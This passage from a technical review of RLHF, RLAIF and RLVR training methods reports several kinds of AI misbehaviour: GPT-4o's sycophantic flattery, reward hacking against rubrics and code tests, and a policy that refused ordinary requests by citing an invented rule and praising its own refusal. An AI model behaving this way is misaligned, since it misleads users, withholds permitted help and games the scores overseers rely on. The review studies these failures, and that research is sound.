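With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, this formula fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks where log *d* equals *a*/*b* − 1. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 at a divergence of about 7.4 and falls back to its starting value at about 55. For larger reward models, *a* stayed almost the same and *b* was smaller, so the peak was higher and occurred at a larger divergence.

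They also optimised by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy generates *n* responses and the reward model selects one. The fitted curve for this method was *d*(*a* − *bd*), with its own constants. They chose that form from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

More comparisons helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance, and four passes over the same data did not raise the gold score. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, keeping the policy closer to its starting point without improving the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

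*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model goes wrong partly because its training data come from the SFT model, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy away from that model. Even unlimited data from the SFT model may not lead to the best policy. The paper therefore retrains the reward model in stages, giving more weight to the comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a failure in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, and training collapsed.

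DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for the tendency to write longer responses did not remove over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

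$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The reasoning treats RLHF as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the quality of the best of *n* draws grows only as the square root of log *n*. The number of comparisons, *M*, limits how many responses the developer can tell apart, and the divergence limit restricts how selectively the policy can choose among them. The tighter of these two limits determines the gain. The divergence limit should therefore rise with log *M*, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7.

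Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M* using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score with noise-free labels, and it still fitted well when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log *M* fitted about as well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. As the data increased 500-fold across the tested range, √log *M* rose only from 2.5 to 3.6. However, the labels came from a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested on real RLHF.

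### What more compute buys

A developer with more compute for RLHF could generate more responses per prompt, use more prompts, or enlarge the reward model or the policy. Hou, Du and colleagues tried all of these in more than 20 training runs on models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters.

Going from one response per prompt to four helped on most tasks, but after that the gains shrank quickly. Going from four to sixteen raised the average score after PPO from 52.3 to 53.0 with the 9-billion-parameter reward model, and from 53.5 to 53.6 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The SFT model had scored 50.7, so most of the improvement came from the first and smallest portion of the compute. The larger reward model helped on reasoning but did worse on AlignBench, a test of general preferences, perhaps because it fitted noise in the human labels.

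More prompts did not help much either. As training went through more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores in maths and programming improved early and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less from RLHF, as Gao and colleagues had found earlier. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. This may be partly because a better starting model leaves less to improve.

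The reward model in these runs also learned from correct and incorrect answers in maths and programming, so the runs don't test human preferences alone. That extra training should have made its scores more reliable, but returns still diminished early. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell as the amount of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%. It concludes that good prompts are scarce.

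Extra compute may be better used on the reward model, depending on what that model has to judge. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive responses as model size and data increased, and larger models also did better on questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective preferences, such as style, showed no such trend. This is a serious limit for RLHF because developers most need human judgement on matters of taste.

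A reward model's architecture also matters. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of ordinary reward models in which the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, improved roughly in line with size, though this trend is based on only three sizes. Writing out the reasoning also takes more compute for every judgement. Data quality can matter more than quantity. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets did no better than one trained on the paper's own curated selection.

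With a given reward model, policy training soon reaches a point after which more training wastes compute or makes the policy worse. The training reward keeps rising past this point, so the developer has to detect it by having people compare responses from successive versions of the policy. To improve the policy further, labellers have to make new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

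People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement itself. The result is sycophancy, in which the language model flatters users or endorses their views when it should not. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators preferred sycophantic responses to correct ones at significant rates. Studies reviewed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, although it is often unclear how much of the increase comes from the reward model and how much from the training algorithm.

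The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product is an update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

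The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the buttons. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

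OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial.

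*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two responses cannot show whether the preferred one is better or only more agreeable. The GPT-4o episode supports the worry about adding more feedback of the same kind, but OpenAI's account suggests that a different reward signal can limit sycophancy if given enough weight. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

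## RLAIF: training on an AI model's judgements

A reward model trained on human comparisons goes out of date as the policy changes, and collecting new comparisons takes time and money. RLAIF makes new comparisons quick and cheap to collect, but the developer has to write down what counts as a good response.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a model to turn down harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harmfulness. Their "constitution" was a short list of written principles, 16 for each stage of training. They started from a model they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

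In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model agrees and names an app to use. The training program then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful or illegal in that response, and the model writes that hacking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program next adds an instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The program runs this critique and rewrite four times for each request, choosing a principle at random each time.

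Bai and colleagues then used SFT to train a pretrained model to give the better answer straight away. They paired the original wifi request with the revised responses, left out the critiques, and trained the model on the pairs. They did the same for about 183,000 requests, more than three-quarters of them written by a model, and added ordinary helpful responses to keep the trained model useful.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two new responses to the wifi request. Another language model reads both alongside one principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and picks A or B. The program records the probability of each letter. If *q* is the probability of A, and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the reward model minimises

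$$-\big[\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

When *q* is 1, this is the same loss as in RLHF, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. When *q* is 0.8, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so an uncertain judgement produces only a moderate difference in score. Bai and colleagues got much better results with these soft labels than with labels of 0 or 1. When they let the judge reason first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target gap at 0.41.

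The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. The reward model also learned from 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers rated the final model as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it almost never dodged a question. However, the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The labellers who produced the older human data had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than from AI labels. AI labels still had a practical advantage, because Anthropic could change what it rewarded by rewriting a principle, without collecting a new dataset.

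Too much training made the model harsh towards users who sent harmful requests. It also added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to those requests.

### Can AI labels replace human ones?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels under the same conditions, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained the small model PaLM 2 XS with reward models that had learned either from human labels or from labels by the much larger PaLM 2 L. People then judged the outputs without knowing which model had written each one.

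| Comparison | Summarising Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, replying safely to harmful prompts, people rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. In summarisation, the RLAIF and RLHF models both wrote longer summaries than the SFT model. After a correction for length, their win rates over SFT fell but remained about equal, at 59% and 61%. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each model's original margin above 50%.

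Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one comparison would cost $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices and $0.67 with a human annotator. Labelling all 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation dataset would cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with human annotators, not counting the time needed to train the annotators.

PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% at which people agree with one another on that dataset. This comparison favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Smaller models did worse. PaLM 2 XS agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position, first or second, even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. To counter this position bias, they asked for each judgement in both orders and averaged the results.

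A strong model may be more useful for writing responses for the student to copy than for giving feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) started with open models trained on GPT-3.5's responses. Feedback from GPT-4 or Claude usually improved these models a lot, in some cases raising their win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on responses written by GPT-4 or Claude worked as well or better for every model they tried, even though the test favoured RLAIF by using the same model to judge the training data and grade the results. Much of RLAIF's apparent benefit in open models had come from making up for SFT on a weaker model's responses.

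A developer who can use a stronger model should therefore try SFT on its responses first. Developers at the frontier often have no stronger model to copy. Lee and colleagues tested something closer to this situation by using the same version of PaLM 2 XS as both the starting policy and the judge, which scored responses from 1 to 10 without a separate reward model. People preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time on helpful dialogue, so a model can apparently improve using its own judgements, at least for a while.

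A small model can sometimes be an adequate judge, too. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that feedback from a judge with only 125 million parameters was about as useful as human feedback, or better, for students of up to 13 billion parameters. That judge was specialised for its task, while PaLM 2 XS was a general model following a prompt.

### Scoring with rubrics

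AI feedback began with choices between two responses, and Lambert describes how developers have since extended it to rubrics. A rubric breaks the quality of a response into separate items that a judge can mark as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question with a reference answer as guidance. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common formula for the reward:

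$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of item *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge model decides that the response meets item *k* and 0 if not. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist or doctor, and 1 for being brief. A short response that gives the warning but doesn't suggest a pharmacist or doctor scores 6/9, or 0.67. It would get the same score if it also recommended a dangerous dose, because no item covers the dose.

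*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this problem in a training run on medical questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained policy with the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The same models made both judgements, so the reversal points to gaps in the rubric more than to a weak judge. Human doctors might have judged differently, but a developer who watched only the rubric score would have thought the run was a success.

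Giving the judge a rubric can still work better than giving it a vaguer instruction. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), models trained with a judge that used a rubric of reasoning errors did better in maths and programming than models trained with a judge that had no rubric. In maths, they also did better than models trained with a reward based only on checking the final answer.

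Some researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy doesn't always train on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts.

### Judges that reason first

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this produces better policies. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on over-optimisation, they used a stronger model as the "gold" standard, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those models as judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

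The table compares some of the judges. Agreement runs from 0 for chance to 100 for a perfect match with the gold judge.

| Judge | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement | Policy's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0 | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0 | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Over-optimises badly |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better than with low effort |
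| 8B, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it still over-optimised. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, where the policy keeps producing new responses and moves towards those the judge scores too highly. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed over-optimisation, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

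When the researchers read the responses behind the high-effort result, they found that the policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned a trick. It refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text that praised the refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons and placed above Gemini 2.5.

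The rising gold score is therefore not evidence that reasoning judges produced a more useful model. The reasoning judges had been trained partly on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the policies scored well only with the judge that trained them. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges also learned the gold judge's errors, so both overrated the same responses.

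### Training on a written specification

The principles in Constitutional AI guided the critiques and labels, but the policy did not have to recall them when it answered. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, trains a reasoning model to recall safety rules as it answers. The developer first generates responses with the relevant rules in the prompt, so that the chain of thought refers to them. A judge given the rules then filters out poor examples. SFT on the remaining examples, with the rules removed from the prompts, teaches the model to recall the rules unaided. In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge with access to the rules supplies the reward. Liu and colleagues cite this work as a successful use of reasoning judges for safety.

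Anthropic has also moved towards longer documents. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles at length, where most principles in the 2022 version took a sentence or two. A longer text can cover more cases, but it also gives the judge more to interpret. If the judge consistently misreads a passage, the policy will learn the misreading.

### Why the border with RLVR has blurred

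A program can check the answer to an equation, but many tasks, such as writing a legal summary, have no answer key. Lambert says modern reinforcement learning environments rely heavily on language models to grade such tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study that used answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found that combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. It also describes a method that checks the final answer and then applies a rubric to the reasoning, to tell a sound solution from a lucky guess.

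Developers can even train the judge itself with RLVR. Liu and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges by comparing each predicted score *ŝ* with the gold score *s*:

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that predicted 4 when the gold score was 7 received a reward of 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. A simple program computed this reward, but the gold score was another model's judgement. The judge then supplied the rewards for the policy, so the policy's training was still RLAIF.

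The border between RLAIF and RLVR is also unclear for agents that operate a computer. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes judges that inspect the live system for evidence that the agent finished the job, instead of only reading a log of what it did. Checking that a file exists is close to RLVR, but deciding whether it contains what the user needed still requires judgement.

### How AI judges fail, and how to notice

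Random mistakes by the judge do limited damage. Suppose a judge marks responses as right (1) or wrong (0) and errs on any response with probability *e*. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 1 − *e* and incorrect ones receive *e*, a difference of 1 − 2*e*. A 20% error rate shrinks the difference from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. This helps explain how *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) can argue that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards while also describing rubric rewards as strongly dependent on verifier quality.

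Consistent mistakes matter more, because the policy can learn to produce them. If a judge gives longer responses higher marks, the policy will write longer responses. A judge may also favour text that resembles its own, so Liu and colleagues avoided using a Qwen model as their gold judge when the judges in training were Qwen models. Mistakes are harder to detect when the policy and the judge lack the same information. If neither has the date a small bridge opened, a confident wrong date can earn full marks.

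Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment for reward hacking. They add a known bias to the judge to see when the policy starts to exploit it. They also study which biases a policy finds easily and which it can exploit most.

In a real run, the developer doesn't know the bias in advance. *Rubric Dropout* recommends testing the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those in training, with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between their scores is a warning, as is a rise in the share of rubric items that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. A developer should also compare responses without the rubric, since the medical run would have passed a check that used the rubric alone. Developers can also easily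 track response length and repeated phrases.

These checks fail when the policy learns to produce a response that both judges score too highly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two scores rose together, which would normally be a good sign. The main clue to the failure was that the scores suddenly began rising faster after 700 to 1,000 updates, when the policy had probably learned to produce such a response.

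### How much compute RLAIF can use

RLAIF removes the shortage of labels that limits RLHF. A developer can have an AI judge relabel responses from the current policy after every round, or score each rollout directly. The developer can also give the judge more compute. Liu and colleagues used as many chips to run their judges as to train the policy, and their best judge generated 23 times as many reasoning tokens as the low-effort one.

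This extra compute helps as long as the judge can still tell better responses from worse ones. More frequent labelling corrects an outdated reward model, but it repeats the judge's consistent mistakes. Mixing in tasks with checkable answers gives the policy some reward that doesn't depend on the judge, but it doesn't correct the judge's scores on open-ended tasks.

The published experiments don't show where the limit lies for a frontier model. Liu and colleagues trained small policies for at most 1,200 updates. A stronger judge might have stayed reliable for longer, and a larger policy might have exploited a weakness sooner. As with RLHF, people need to compare the latest responses with earlier ones before the developer adds compute. Liu and colleagues confirmed the trick by checking about a hundred responses by hand, which is a small job compared with a full training run that occupied 64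 chips for about 120 hours.

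## RLVR: training on answers that can be checked

RLHF and RLAIF fail when the policy finds responses that a reward model or judge overrates. RLVR makes such responses harder to find by using only tasks whose answers a program can check.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and trained with PPO after a stage of preference tuning. Others had rewarded correct answers only in maths. *Tulu 3* applied the idea to several kinds of task, including instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Scores rose on targeted tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and held steady on other tasks.

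### One training step

RLVR follows the same loop as other reinforcement learning. For each prompt in a batch, the policy generates a group of rollouts, commonly 16. The verifier extracts the answer from each rollout and scores it 1 if correct and 0 if not. The training program then converts these scores into advantages and uses them to update the policy.

Many RLVR runs compute the advantages with GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 to avoid training PPO's critic, a network usually about as large as the policy. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

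$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts at a problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. It applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt and limits the update with PPO's clipping. If all 8 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the compute used to generate the attempts is wasted.

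Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the rarer outcome. With 7 of 8 correct, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has +0.38. The division can also magnify trivial differences when the reward covers more than correctness. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but a small length penalty leaves four with a reward of 0.99 and four with 0.98. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had failed. Cursor, which makes a code editor, dropped the division for this reason when it trained its coding model (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The choice matters less when correctness is the main reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with and without the division for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths.

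### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

OpenAI showed with its o1 models in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT. It used a prompt template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score, based on an answer key or code tests, and a score for using the markers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model because it had found that policies exploit them in large runs. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

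R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew longer throughout training and increasingly included second approaches and checks of earlier steps, although it had been given no examples of such reasoning. The responses were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For R1, DeepSeek added other training stages to fix these problems. The table shows the scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model.

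| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RLVR only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1: SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1: reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1: SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1: reinforcement learning with verifiers and reward models | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

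The first round of reinforcement learning added 15 points on AIME and almost nothing on IFEval, while the last round improved general responses the most. R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, less than the value of one of the test's 30 problems. The extra stages therefore made the model much more useful without making it clearly better at competition maths. Nature Asia reported the same final AIME scores when *Nature* published the work in 2025.

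The result depended on a strong base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of maths and code, and on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this let it produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Researchers still disagree about how much RLVR adds new abilities rather than making existing ones more reliable.

### Making answers checkable

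A verifier can only be as accurate as its answer key or tests, and much of the work in RLVR goes into preparing them. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. It included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which are easy to mark, but when a question has four options, a policy that guesses at random earns the reward a quarter of the time.

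*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewrites its maths questions so that every answer is a whole number, which avoids problems with guessing and formatting. If the original answer was (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new answer is *a* + *b* + *c*. A simple program can then compare answers without having to recognise equivalent formulas.

Training on code requires tests that incorrect programs fail. For competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. It threw out any case that known correct solutions failed, then kept the cases that known incorrect solutions failed. Even so, the model being trained can sometimes pass the tests without solving the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

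### From single answers to long agent tasks

Suppose the date-sorting function from the earlier example is part of a large codebase, and a user reports that invoices appear in the wrong order. To fix this, the policy has to find the function, reproduce the fault, edit the file and run the program again. Cursor's Composer 2 has tools to read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. A rollout for such a task consists of many turns in which the policy calls tools and reads their output. At the end, the verifier tests the resulting codebase.

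A single reward at the end has to cover all of this, which makes failures more common and harder to learn from. If a task needs 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes 12% of its attempts. In a group of eight, every attempt would fail about 35% of the time, even though some may have come much closer than others. *TRCA* (2026) adds scores for individual steps, so a group can still provide a signal when every attempt fails. But the scores come from a rubric, which brings back some of the weaknesses of RLAIF.

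Long tasks can also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so Composer 2 summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed later.

Composer 2's training was not purely RLVR. Its reward also covered concise code, good engineering practice and communication style, and Cursor sometimes added rewards during training to correct bad habits. At one point the model began to write long chains of thought in code comments. Cursor also penalised effort, using the formula

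$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. If *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds only 0.10. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the policy to finish easy tasks quickly but still lets it keep working on hard ones.

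### Asynchronous training

In a synchronous run, the training program can't update the policy until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes. This wastes little time on short maths problems but a lot on software tasks, where a rollout can take more than an hour. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took so long, and suggested asynchronous evaluation as a remedy.

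Asynchronous training divides the chips into two groups. One generates rollouts while the other updates the policy. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips for generation and 16 for training. The policy has often changed by the time a rollout reaches the trainers. PPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities corrects for part of the difference, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the two versions of the policy differ.

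The simplest arrangement generates a large batch of rollouts and makes several updates from it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the last update used rollouts from a policy that was 15 updates old. PipelineRL, a newer arrangement, sends each new version of the policy to the generators immediately, even in the middle of a rollout, so later tokens in a rollout can come from a more recent policy than earlier ones. The trainers pause if they get too far ahead of the generators.

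Khatri and colleagues found that both arrangements reached a similar final pass rate on held-out maths problems, but PipelineRL used less compute because fewer chips sat idle. Capping the trainers' lead at four updates worked as well as capping it at eight. Cursor also updates the policy during rollouts, because its coding tasks are long.

When rollouts are too old, the log shows ratios far from 1 and a growing share of clipped tokens, and the reward may then drop suddenly. The same signs can appear with fresh rollouts, because the generation and training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer. With this change to their early recipe, they expected the pass rate to level off at 61% instead of 52%. Models such as Composer 2 send each token through only a few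 of many sub-networks, called "experts", and small numerical differences can change which experts are used. To prevent this, Cursor records the experts used during generation and uses the same ones in training.

The loss function also affects how well training works with old rollouts. PPO's clipping can remove a token from the update when its ratio passes the limit. CISPO, an alternative loss, keeps the token but caps its weight. Khatri and colleagues expected CISPO to reach a much higher pass rate than the clipped loss under their early recipe. Under their final recipe, the two losses reached similar pass rates, but CISPO used compute more efficiently and needed less tuning.

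### Repairing plain GRPO

The DAPO paper first applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. It then made five changes, each on top of the previous ones.

| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | Penalties for sound but long reasoning | 36% |
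| Raise the upper clipping limit | Entropy collapse | 38% |
| Penalise length gradually near the limit | Abrupt penalties at the cut-off | 41% |
| Give every token in a group equal weight | Growth in length without better answers | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | Groups with no signal | 50% |

Replacing the groups with no signal brought the largest gain, but DAPO tested this only after the other four changes, so it might have helped less on its own. DAPO also reached its score with half as many updates as DeepSeek's run, but it saved less than half the compute because replacing groups means generating more rollouts for each update.

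### Groups with no signal

For a problem that the policy solves with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts provides no signal is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is about 1% when the success rate *p* is 0.5, 43% when *p* is 0.9 and 92% when *p* is 0.01. Problems of middling difficulty therefore give the most signal for the compute. As the policy improves, these problems become too easy. In the DAPO run, the share of problems with every attempt correct kept rising. A developer should log this share separately from the share with every attempt wrong, because too many solved problems mean the developer needs harder ones, while too many failed problems mean the developer needs easier ones or a stronger starting model.

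*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of all-wrong groups and relative performance across training checkpoints. A weaker policy also fails more often, so the correlation does not show that these wasted groups caused the poor performance.

DAPO discards groups with no signal only after generating them. GRESO uses results from earlier passes through the data to predict which problems will give no signal, and skips them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops agent rollouts partway if the group seems likely to give no signal. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the policy had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the final pass rate. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) instead makes the attempts in a group less alike by sampling responses that cover more of the possibilities. It reached the same accuracy in half as many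 steps.

A larger group can also help on hard problems. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, going from 8 rollouts to 32 lowers the chance of getting no signal from 92% to 72%, but it takes four times as much generation. Khatri and colleagues held the total number of rollouts per update fixed and found little difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. Increasing the total from 768 to 2,048 had a larger effect, slowing early progress but raising the expected final pass rate from 61% to 64.5%.

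### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

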